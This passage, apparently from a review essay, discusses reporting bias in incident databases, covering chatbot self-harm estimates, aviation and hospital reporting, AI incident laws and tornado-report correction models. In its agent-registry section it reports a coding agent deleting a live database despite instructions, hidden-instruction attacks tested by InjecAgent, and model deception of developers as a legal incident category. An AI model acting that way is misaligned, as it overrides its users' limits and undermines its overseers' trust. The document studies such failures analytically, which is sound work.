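Mengesha and colleagues also argue that the direction of a trend is more reliable than an estimate of the total, provided that the method of measurement stays fixed. If an analyst divides one year's count by the previous year's, a constant reporting probability cancels out. A database that captures one harm in a thousand in both years therefore shows the correct percentage change.

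Their framework starts with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and classifies the result:

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

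A harm is "unclassifiable" if the data cannot establish both directions. A harm can be "mitigating" even while total harm grows, because exposure may rise faster than harm per exposure falls.

### Chatbots and self-harm

No source directly gives the number of harmful conversations in the self-harm case study, so the researchers built an estimate from several published figures.

They began with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% who are in the United States, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they estimated that 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and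 September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Those with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Undesired replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its result of about 0.55 is close to the correct value. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

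- OpenAI's figures hold for all chatbots. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, and Character.AI, a service popular with teenagers, offers chatbot personas designed to agree with users.
- The 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, applies to both years and to US users.
- Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week.
- People use the default model, and its replies in everyday conversations resemble those in OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately challenging ones. Some models also become less reliable in long conversations.
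- The number of users grew in a straight line between the published figures.

Errors in the estimated number of users affect harm and exposure alike, so they largely cancel in the ratio, as the argument about stable bias predicts, but errors in the estimated quality of replies do not. The estimated share of undesired replies was constant until July 2025, so the entire improvement occurs in the last five months of that year and depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models.

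The downward trend in harm per exposure does not depend entirely on the assumption that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. If ChatGPT handled 65% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and undesired replies elsewhere stayed at 60%, harm per exposure would still fall to about 0.71 of its 2024 level, provided that OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations.

The researchers' simulation assigns a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating". It assumes that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by a factor of about 1.5. It also assumes that these errors are independent, although the harm estimates are calculated from the exposure estimates.

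Incident records contribute almost nothing to this result. Matching AIID entries rose sixfold, from two to twelve, while exposure tripled, so records per conversation doubled. If the estimates of harm are correct, the reporting probability rose by a factor of 3.6, or by 1.8 if only individual cases are counted (two in 2024 and six in 2025). These counts are too small to prove much, and the researchers' own procedure is to draw no conclusion about a trend in database counts if either period has fewer than three matches. Still, a rise in the reporting probability is plausible, because prominent news stories and lawsuits about chatbots and suicide gave journalists more reason to look for cases.

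### When a constant bias changes

The argument about stable bias is stronger where the law requires reports. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems to the road safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the simulation gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%. Companies have less freedom than journalists to decide what to report, but the comparison still depends on whether the regulator kept the same rules and companies followed them equally well in both years.

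Another of their cases shows how easily the bias can change. The telecommunications company Verizon compiles its annual data breach report from cases that outside organisations contribute. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 in the year ending October 2024 to 50 in the year ending October 2025, while the total for the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attribute the fall at large firms mainly to chance and to changes in who contributed data, and conclude that the trend in AI-enabled attacks on these firms cannot be classified.

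Two lists of the same harm can also disagree about its trend. For wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors in the United States, the AIID contained six harms in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, according to the language model's assessment. The American Civil Liberties Union's list had two cases in each of those years. The researchers also declined to classify this trend.

Comparing report counts requires a constant reporting probability, which is especially doubtful when an analyst evaluates a new AI safeguard. Companies often introduce safeguards after a scandal, when journalists and users are already looking for further failures. If a safeguard halves the number of harmful incidents while publicity doubles the probability that each is reported, the number of records stays the same and the safeguard appears useless.

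### The case against having no test

Supporters of this view reply that without these reports, there would often be no relevant test at all. *Extreme Weather Bench* points out that most evaluations of AI weather models average errors over the whole globe, which rewards smooth forecasts and reveals little about dangerous weather. Without storm reports, developers would have even less evidence on whether their models can predict outbreaks of hail and tornadoes. A similar argument supports testing AI guardrails on reported failures, as the RealHarm dataset does, because invented test cases may not resemble the failures that occur in practice.

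Mengesha and colleagues compare their work to epidemiology, which also has to "draw sensible conclusions from imperfect data". They add that a failed attempt to answer a question is useful if it shows which data are missing.

The reply is convincing when the difference between two detectors is large and appears in both well-covered and poorly covered places. It is weaker when the detectors have different strengths and the tester has only a pooled score. In the two-detector example, a buyer who relied on the pooled records would choose the worse detector, while one who tossed a coin would choose the better one half the time. Mengesha and colleagues do not claim that any test is better than none, since under their framework the analyst abstains when the evidence is too thin.

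## The view that reports show who reports, and that collection must change

Some safety researchers think analysts should decline to draw conclusions from reports far more often. People file voluntary reports only when they notice an event, have time to write it down and do not fear the consequences. When any of these conditions changes, the number of reports changes, even if the number of events stays the same. On this view, a count of voluntary reports mainly measures reporting behaviour, and analysing the count alone cannot produce a measure of safety.

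People who hold this view propose different remedies. Some would keep voluntary reports but treat each one as a case to investigate, and never calculate a rate from them. Others want laws that require companies to report, so that the records depend less on goodwill.

### Why hospital staff do or do not report

Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation, and their staff now report falls, wrong medicines and missing equipment. Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that the number of such reports is a particularly poor measure of safety. Reporting systems pick up only a tiny fraction of the events that harm patients. Fewer reports of a hazard may mean that the hazard has lessened, or that staff have grown used to it, become tired of reporting it or stopped noticing it.

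A rise in reports is just as ambiguous. Many health systems aim for ever more reports because frequent reporting suggests a good safety culture, but repeated reports of the same kind of event also suggest that nobody has learned from the earlier ones. Patient falls, for example, make up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents that staff had reported to the UK National Health Service's national system. Falls are a well-known problem, and Macrae thinks hospitals could count them better by other means.

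Research on hospital staff suggests some reasons why events go unreported. *Improving patient safety through identifying barriers to reporting medication administration errors* (2021), a review of studies of nurses, lists long forms, heavy workloads, unclear definitions of an error, punitive managers and fear of legal action as barriers. Some nurses did not realise an error had occurred. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (2025) also found that punishment was a major deterrent, and that lack of feedback discouraged reporting.

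These obstacles differ between wards, so reporting is uneven as well as incomplete. Suppose a hospital installs software that flags possible medication errors, then checks the alarms against staff reports. On a ward where managers punish mistakes, nurses report fewer of them, so the hospital counts more of the software's correct alarms as false.

Fear of blame could also reverse a pattern found in storm reports, where severe events are the most likely to be recorded. A nurse may readily report a broken bed but not an overdose she gave by mistake. Measured recall would then be too low, rather than too high, for a detector that does best on serious errors.

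### Voluntary reports in aviation

Aviation has done an unusual amount to remove the fear of blame. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in the United States have been able to report unsafe situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, funds the system, but NASA runs it and does not reveal anyone's identity to the FAA. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, if someone breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided that it has found no violation by them in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

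Even so, the FAA advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that NASA also says the reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. Some people have never heard of the system, and motives for reporting differ widely between parts of the industry. Some people report mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule, although the FAA thinks this is becoming less common. The incentive may add a bias, because a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude gains protection by reporting it, while a passenger jet's crew who merely saw something dangerous gain nothing.

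ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, a 22-fold increase. Commercial aviation became much safer over the same decades, so greater danger is very unlikely to explain the increase. There are more flights than in the 1970s, but people can also now report online. Between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, the annual total fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656. Dividing reports by flights would correct for exposure, but the result would still depend on both how often incidents occur and how readily people report them.

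The public database is also a selection from these reports. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter it, and NASA passes reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. The ASRS database therefore has no accidents on which to test a cockpit warning system. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the reports are not verified. NASA does combine several reports of the same event into one record, which prevents some of the duplicates found in AI incident databases.

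*Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA paper, describes voluntary reports as complementary to data from mandatory, statistical and monitoring systems. NASA also tried to collect statistical data by surveying pilots in its NAOMS project. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended against using the published data to calculate rates or trends because the project had too many deficiencies. For example, their committee found no evidence that the team had analysed the first responses to identify problems early. Surveying a planned sample avoids relying on people who come forward, but it does not guarantee a usable rate.

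### The same argument applied to AI incidents

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) apply Macrae's argument to the AIID. They analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, along with 4,743 linked reports, and concluded that the database is not a straightforward record of AI failures. The press favours surprising or controversial stories, and the reports that reach the database are almost all in English and come disproportionately from a few prolific contributors.

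Even the number of reports per incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is a poor measure of press attention. One contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

The database's editors have also tried to obtain accounts from the companies involved. Since 2023 they have tagged reports that contain an official response from a developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found tagged responses for only 48 incidents, and 97% of these responses did not meet the editors' definition of an official response. Many were statements that journalists or regulators had obtained, or reactions from parents, victims and legislators. The few genuine responses, such as Microsoft's blog post about its offensive chatbot Tay, promised improvement without explaining what the company would change. Inviting companies to respond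 has therefore added very little information from the organisations that know most about the failures.

Richards and colleagues still value the AIID as evidence of how society reacts to AI failures. They compare similar incidents that did and did not receive a response. Incidents where one organisation both developed and deployed the system make up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses, so having an identifiable culprit does not seem to lead to more accountability. This comparison has the same weakness as a count of harms, because a response appears only if someone submitted an article about it. With 48 incidents, chance could also explain much of the gap.

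### Reports as cases to investigate

Macrae wants hospitals to keep incident reports but treat each one as the start of an inquiry, as airlines do. Safety specialists illustrate this with an orange wire. If an engineer finds a defective wire in one aircraft, airlines check every aircraft of that type. One report is enough to start an inquiry. According to a saying in aviation safety, early reports are often inaccurate and usually entirely wrong, but a report needs little detail because investigators will establish the facts.

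Some kinds of bias are helpful when reports are used in this way. When an airline publicises a hazard, more staff look out for it and more reports arrive. The extra reports make the trend unreliable, but they give investigators more examples to work with. Macrae nevertheless objects to campaigns for more reports of every kind, because they can bury new hazards under familiar ones. In a reply, *Opportunities for incident reporting*, researchers who had analysed over 50,000 primary care reports agree that collecting more reports is not a goal in itself, but they see an opportunity in more targeted reporting.

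Kumar and colleagues take this approach to AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools on a user's behalf. Their registry contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. It includes real failures as well as vulnerabilities that researchers found before anyone came to harm. The researchers explicitly refuse to calculate failure rates from it, and their own figures show why:

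| How the event came to light | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to or by the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of records, but this share depends almost entirely on how many records come from each route. If security researchers published twice as many vulnerabilities next year, the share would fall even if agents were no safer. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved real harm. This rises to 31% without the website that contributed the most records, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

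Researchers can still use the registry to find gaps in a test. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry holds 92 failures that involved no attacker. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A monitor could pass every InjecAgent case without being tested on this kind of failure. Uneven reporting cannot undermine this conclusion, because it does not depend on how common such failures are.

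A buyer choosing between two monitors, however, needs to know how often each one misses harmful actions and how often it raises false alarms, and a list of cases can't provide those rates. Developers can rebuild reported incidents as tests, but the results will still depend on which incidents people reported. Anyone who wants to estimate a rate from event records therefore needs a better way to collect those records.

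### Proposals to widen collection

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires organisations to report certain incidents. Voluntary reporting invites individuals and groups to report incidents under clear guidelines, and citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdogs. The AIID and its counterpart AIAAIC rely on citizen reporting, so there is no guarantee that anyone will submit a given incident.

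Dixon and Frase studied reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. They found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports meant that some incidents were missing and that analysts could not compare the data. They therefore want a central authority to set minimum requirements for every agency that collects data on AI incidents. They also suggest exploring automatic collection of technical data, and they recommend an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Its investigators would supply the details that Macrae considers more useful than the original report.

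*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identifies seven choices the designer of a reporting system must make. The last column of the table applies the paper's scheme to ASRS.

| Choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning |
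| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Aviation staff, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly before harm; accidents excluded |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
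| What happens next | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and shared records |

The goal of a reporting system limits the other choices in its design. If a regulator that can impose fines also asks for voluntary reports, the people with the most to report have good reason not to. Wei and Heim note that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, and they suggest that each goal may need its own system. ASRS achieves a similar separation by having NASA collect the reports and the FAA handle punishment.

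They also recommend asking many kinds of people for reports. One study they cite estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

The 91% figure is far above the tiny fraction Macrae describes in hospitals, so under-reporting on the scale seen in hospitals is not inevitable. But wildlife collisions may be an unusually easy case, because the crew often know at once that they have hit a bird, the definition leaves little room for argument, and nobody is likely to blame them.

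Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, gives a legal reason why companies do not report incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he writes that he had always expected companies and governments to build a shared body of incident data with the AIID, but that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. To win damages under US tort law, a claimant must prove a harm. A company that documents the harms its AI has caused may therefore be creating evidence against itself, because a court can order it to hand over such records. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

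McGregor concludes that companies need to bring their legal and engineering teams together. Engineers would collect incidents internally, and lawyers would translate them into new engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. He points out that many companies already collect complaints and bug reports, which serve a similar purpose without being labelled as harms.

This arrangement could make products safer, but it would do little to help people outside the company test a detector. The company would keep the records private, and a requirement such as "block this type of reply" leaves out most of what a tester needs to reconstruct the original conversation.

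McGregor recommends that governments collect reports of security incidents first and extend collection to other safety incidents later. Cybersecurity already has ways of sharing information about vulnerabilities, and companies resist them less because the reports are not primarily about harm to customers. A database that began this way would probably omit many of the failures without an attacker that Kumar and colleagues found. McGregor partly anticipates this problem and asks governments to label such data explicitly as security incidents, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of AI harm in general.

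### Which harms the new AI laws cover

Legislators have already made some reports compulsory. In China, a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, according to Wei and Heim. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in the EU and two US states. Each of these laws defines a narrow category of incident that triggers the duty to report, but none defines "incident" in general.

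| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the category | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| What it includes | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control of a model; certain deception of the developer by a model |
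| Events before any harm | Not included | Only the deception category |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version required much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*).

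The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 73, which concerns serious incidents with such systems, will therefore probably produce few reports before then. The European Commission has published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

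The definitions would produce very different databases from the same events. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts and the user dies. The EU definition of a serious incident includes deaths that an AI system indirectly leads to, so the provider would have to report this one if the duty applied to that chatbot. California's four categories do not obviously include it, because nobody has stolen the model's weights or lost control of the model. An analyst who compared official reports from the two places might wrongly conclude that chatbots were more dangerous in Europe.

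The biased credit-scoring model from the earlier funnel example may well breach fundamental rights, so the EU definition could cover it, but the company can report only what somebody has noticed. Automated monitoring misses some incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The reporting form can further limit what gets recorded. In the Commission's template, the question about who suffered harm focuses on users, while the OECD's proposed framework also lists groups such as children, trade unions and businesses. In the credit example, the user of the model is arguably the bank, and the rejected applicants are not users.

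A report to an authority also does little to help independent testers unless the authority publishes it in a usable form. McGregor writes that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports on a large scale does not yet exist. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the relevant terms and open a path to federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary reporting.

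### Whether a duty to report removes the bias

Road traffic gives an early indication of what compulsory reporting can achieve. The US safety regulator receives compulsory reports on automated vehicles and also investigates crashes involving driver assistance. Dixon and Frase cite more than 736 reported crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot by 2023. Of the AIID incidents that Richards and colleagues examined, 41 involved Tesla crashes as of March 2025. The figures cover different periods and use different definitions, and one AIID incident can describe several crashes. Still, a gap this large suggests that many crashes on official lists never reach a database built from news articles.

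Fuller reporting on one side can make a comparison less fair. A company has to tell the federal regulator about its automated cars' crashes, whereas a driver who scrapes a parked car may tell nobody. Suppose automated cars and human drivers each have ten crashes per million miles, but nine of the automated cars' crashes are recorded and only five of the human drivers'. The automated cars then appear 80% more dangerous. To compare them fairly, an analyst has to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. Comparisons between companies have a similar problem, because manufacturers learn of more crashes, and so report more, when their cars automatically send data after an impact.

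Data breaches are another example. Kumar and colleagues mention VCDB's warning to users that legal requirements skew the contents of this public database of disclosed breaches. If the law requires only some kinds of organisation to disclose breaches, those kinds will appear to suffer more breaches than others.

A severity threshold can distort a detector's score in the same way. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 harms in a year, 100 of them severe. A content filter flags 90% of the severe harms and 50% of the others. At first, people report 50% of the severe harms and 10% of the others. A new law then raises the reporting rate for severe harms to 90% and changes nothing else.

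| | All harms | Records before the law | Records after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Other | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 180 |
| Flagged by the filter | 540 | 90 | 126 |
| Recall | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

After the law, the database is more complete, but the filter's measured recall is further from its true value. Severe harms, which the filter detects best, now make up half of the records but only a tenth of all harms. The law has therefore increased the covariance between reporting and detection in the earlier formula.

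The law does help a tester who looks only at severe harms. It raises the number of usable records from 50 to 90, which reduces the standard error of measured recall from about four percentage points to three. If companies report nearly every severe harm, it also matters much less which ones people would have reported voluntarily. Mandatory reporting can therefore remove much of the bias among the events it covers, while increasing the difference between those events and the rest.

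This benefit depends on companies applying the definition in the same way. Words such as "serious" and "catastrophic" leave room for judgement, and a company that fears a lawsuit has reason to interpret them narrowly. Companies would also have to decide whether to count one failure with many victims as one incident or many. The Dutch benefits scandal posed this problem for the AIID's editors, and Sidhu and colleagues list it as unresolved. A company that switched from one report per failure to one per victim would raise the count even if the harm stayed the same.

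Lower thresholds would bring in more events, and Dixon and Frase have argued in later work for a duty to report every incident and near miss. But someone has to write and review those reports, and Macrae's example of the patient falls shows how routine cases can dominate a system that collects everything. A legislator who lowers a high threshold exchanges a nearly complete record of a small set of events for a larger record that is probably less complete.

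A legal duty to report thus shifts much of the bias from people's motives to thresholds and definitions. This helps testers, because they can look up the threshold in the statute but not a nurse's reasons for staying silent. They can score a detector separately on events that companies must report and events that people report voluntarily, and state which kind each result applies to. They still depend on voluntary reports for harms below the threshold.

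## The view that reporting can be modelled and corrected

Testers can learn from a statute which harms companies have to report. Most events aren't covered by such a rule, but reporting may still follow patterns that researchers can estimate. Some researchers therefore build a statistical model of what affects reporting, such as the number of people nearby, and use it to estimate events from records. For example, if people in one area report a third of all events, the area probably had about three times as many events as records.

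### Why counts alone are not enough

Nobody observes the reporting probability directly. Suppose events follow a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently at an average rate λ. If people report each event independently with probability p, the records also follow a Poisson process, with rate λp. A county that averages 10 tornadoes a decade, all reported, therefore produces the same pattern of records as a county that averages 40, a quarter of them reported. More years of records would not distinguish the two counties, because the counts depend only on the product of λ and p.

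Two kinds of outside information can separate how often events happen from how often people report them. The first is a variable, such as population, that affects reporting but not the hazard. If two neighbouring counties have the same weather but the more populous one files twice as many tornado reports per square kilometre, people there are about twice as likely to report a tornado. This gives only the ratio of the two reporting probabilities. The second is an anchor, a place or kind of event with nearly complete reporting, which is needed to set their level. If people report every tornado in the more populous county, the reporting probability is 1 there and about 0.5 in the other county.

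The ratio is enough to correct recall, but correcting precision also requires the anchor.

Both kinds of information are harder to find for AI incidents. A country with more technology journalists probably reports more incidents, but it may also use more AI systems and so have more harm. Fatal crashes of self-driving cars could be a reference point for estimating how often other crashes are reported, but they are little help in estimating how often people report a biased credit score.

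### Counting tornadoes like animals

Anderson, Wikle and colleagues (2005), in *Population Influences on Tornado Reports in the United States*, adapted a method that ecologists use to count animals. An observer in a forest sees most of the animals nearby and few of those further away. Ecologists assume that the animals are evenly spread, so they can attribute the fall in sightings to distance. For tornadoes, the researchers replaced distance with the inverse of population density:

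p = exp(−θ/x)

Here x is a county's population density, and θ controls how quickly reporting falls as density declines. The curve approaches 1 in crowded counties, which provides the anchor. The researchers estimated θ from the data and assumed that tornadoes were equally frequent, per unit of area, throughout each small region they studied.

They applied the model to six cities and the two rings of counties around each, using reports from 1953 to 2001. Oklahoma County, the most densely populated in its region, had 74 reported tornadoes and an estimated 74 to 76 in total. Major County, the most sparsely populated, had 30 reported and an estimated 55 to 90 in total. By these estimates, people reported at least 97% of tornadoes in Oklahoma County but only 33% to 54% in Major County.

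Around Atlanta, Champaign and Des Moines, reports of stronger tornadoes depended less on population than reports of weak ones, as expected if stronger tornadoes are harder to miss. Around Oklahoma City, they depended more on it. In the most sparsely populated county there, the estimated probability of being reported was 0.62 for weak tornadoes (F0 and F1 on the Fujita scale) and 0.22 for stronger ones. The Fujita scale grades tornadoes by the damage they do, so the researchers suspect that strong tornadoes received low ratings where there was little to destroy. This is a problem for Hales's proposal to score detectors separately on significant events. If a tornado has to damage something to count as significant, that score may depend on population even more than the overall score does.

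### A model of the central United States

*A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias* covers a much larger area. The researchers took tornado reports from 1975 to 2016 and removed duplicates. They divided a square 1,800 km on each side into cells 10 km across, leaving out the north-eastern corner because of the Great Lakes. They had about 28,000 reports and a similar number of cells, so the average cell had roughly one report in 42 years. Chance therefore has a large effect on the count in any one cell.

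They then looked for a variable to predict reporting and tested ten, one at a time. Population density explained about 12% of the variation in reports between cells. Road density explained 7%, distance to the nearest city of 100,000 people 6%, and the ruggedness of the terrain 5%. Combinations of variables brought no worthwhile improvement, so the final model uses population density alone:

reporting probability = m + (1 − m) × exp(−bx)

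In this formula, x is how far a cell's population density falls below a threshold, on a logarithmic scale. Above the threshold, x is zero and the reporting probability is 1. The constant b sets how quickly the probability declines below the threshold, and m is a floor that keeps it above zero in empty areas.

The expected number of records in a cell is this probability multiplied by the expected number of tornadoes. The researchers let the expected number of tornadoes vary between squares 100 km across but held it constant within each square. Differences in records between crowded and empty cells in the same square therefore indicate how reporting depends on population. Because a single storm system can produce many tornadoes, the researchers modelled the counts with a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than a Poisson distribution.

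A Bayesian analysis also needs prior distributions, which state how plausible each value is before the researchers look at the data. The priors here were wide, with any expected number of tornadoes between 0 and 10 per cell equally plausible, for example. With wide priors, the estimates normally depend mainly on the data, but these data determine only the product of λ and p. When the researchers first fitted the model to each region separately, the estimated reporting probabilities jumped at regional borders for no plausible reason. Most of the jumps disappeared when they added a threshold, a floor and a single reporting curve for the whole area.

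They set the threshold at about 100 people per square kilometre, roughly where the number of reports stopped rising with population density. Floor values of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 fitted the records about equally well. The researchers chose 0.3 because the lower values seemed implausible on the western plains, where storm chasers are common and people can see a long way.

The model estimates that people reported about 45% of tornadoes in the area, which would make the true number about 2.2 times the recorded one. The estimated share reported was over 90% within 5 km of a large city and fell below 70% at 20 to 25 km from a city of more than 100,000 people. The final model does not include distance, so the figures by distance reflect how population thins out around cities.

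The researchers conclude that official scores overstate both the share of US tornadoes that forecasters warn of and the share of warnings that are false. They add that better reporting over time has probably lowered both scores. A forecaster looking only at the official figures could mistake this drop for a change in skill.

### How much the checks can show

To check the model, the researchers divided the area into ten parts and predicted the records in each part using a model fitted to the other nine. The predictions explained only about 16% of the variation between cells 10 km across, but 73% at 50 km and more than 90% at 100 km or more. The model captures the broader pattern well, but the counts in individual 10 km cells are mostly noise.

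However, this check compares predicted records with actual records, so a model with twice as many tornadoes and half the reporting probability would pass equally well. The check therefore supports the link between population density and reports, but the 45% figure depends on the anchor.

Potvin, Broyles and colleagues, in *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency*, later extended the data to 2018 and estimated the threshold and the floor instead of fixing them by hand. The estimated share of tornadoes that were reported was again 45%, with a 90% credible interval of 42% to 48%. The interval is narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the form of the model. When the researchers let the effect of population density change over time, the estimated threshold rose to almost 10,000 people per square kilometre and the reported share fell to 21%. They rejected this threshold as implausible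 and fixed it at 100 people per square kilometre, which raised the share to 44%.

Canadian studies had put the threshold at only six or seven people per square kilometre. Potvin and colleagues see no obvious reason why reporting would be so much better in Canada and suspect that those studies failed to separate λ from p. But their own threshold may also be too low, because the model fits poorly in the most crowded cells. A higher threshold would mean people reported less than 45% of tornadoes.

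Their results also support the suspicion about ratings in Oklahoma. They estimate that about three times as many tornadoes were capable of at least F2 damage as the database rates F2 or higher.

### A bias that shrinks over time

The gap between town and country has narrowed on the central Plains. In *The decreasing population bias in tornado reports over the central Plains*, Elsner, Michaels and colleagues (2013) studied May and June tornadoes in a region centred on Russell, Kansas. They estimated the density of reports at different distances from the nearest town of more than 1,000 people. The density close to towns was 149% higher than in the remotest countryside between 1961 and 1970, but only 12% higher between 2002 and 2011. They suggest that the growing number of storm spotters and chasers may explain the change.

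Potvin and colleagues used a model to estimate that the share of tornadoes people reported roughly doubled between 1975 and 2018. The share stopped rising in the last 10 to 15 years of that period, when nearly half of tornadoes still went unreported.

The two results are compatible, because reporting can be uniform without being complete. Kansas also attracts many storm chasers, so reporting there may be more uniform than elsewhere in the central United States. Recall scores from recent Kansas data may therefore be fairly trustworthy even if precision scores are not.

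The trend also limits how long a correction stays valid. Applying a reporting curve from the 1960s to records from 2010 would add far too many rural tornadoes.

### If towns or terrain affect tornadoes themselves

These models assume that population affects how many tornadoes are reported but not how many occur. Suppose a town has 12 records and an equally large rural area nearby has 6. If both places have the same hazard and people report every tornado in the town, rural reporting is 50% and 6 tornadoes are missing. But if towns somehow cause 50% more tornadoes, the rural area had only 8, rural reporting is 75%, and 2 tornadoes are missing. The correction would still add 6, including 4 that never happened.

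The newer model of Potvin and colleagues cannot detect this mistake. To separate λ from p, it assumes that true tornado frequency does not vary with population density, so it would treat any real effect of towns as a difference in reporting. The shrinking gap in Kansas is somewhat reassuring, because a physical effect of towns is unlikely to have almost disappeared within a few decades.

Terrain is a more serious candidate. In *The Relationship between Elevation Roughness and Tornado Activity*, Elsner, Fricker and colleagues examined 6,749 tornadoes on the central Great Plains between 1950 and 2014. They defined roughness as the difference between the highest and lowest nearby elevations and found that, with population held constant, the tornado rate rose by 2.3% for each metre decrease in roughness. A grid cell with 10 tornadoes and a roughness of 25 m would be expected to have almost 16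 if its roughness were 5 m.

Rough ground may disturb the air flowing into a storm, but people can also see further across flat land. If visibility were the explanation, the effect should have weakened as more storm chasers got close to tornadoes. Instead, it was slightly stronger in data from 1995 onwards, so the researchers think visibility is probably not the cause. Their argument is indirect, since chasers also benefit from a clear view.

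A modeller who treated terrain purely as an obstacle to reporting would add about six tornadoes to the rough cell. If the terrain actually reduces the number of tornadoes, all six are fictitious. Leaving terrain out of the model causes less error in this region, because roughness has almost no correlation with population density and so hardly affects the estimated reporting curve. In a region where few people live in the hills, the effects of terrain and population density would be much harder to separate.

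### Correcting loss records with satellite images

Another approach is to find a measurement that reporters cannot influence. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, applied this to SHELDUS, a database of disaster losses in US counties. Satellite images can show, for instance, that floodwater has covered built-up land. Such a measurement, called a proxy, depends on the physical damage but not on how carefully local officials record losses.

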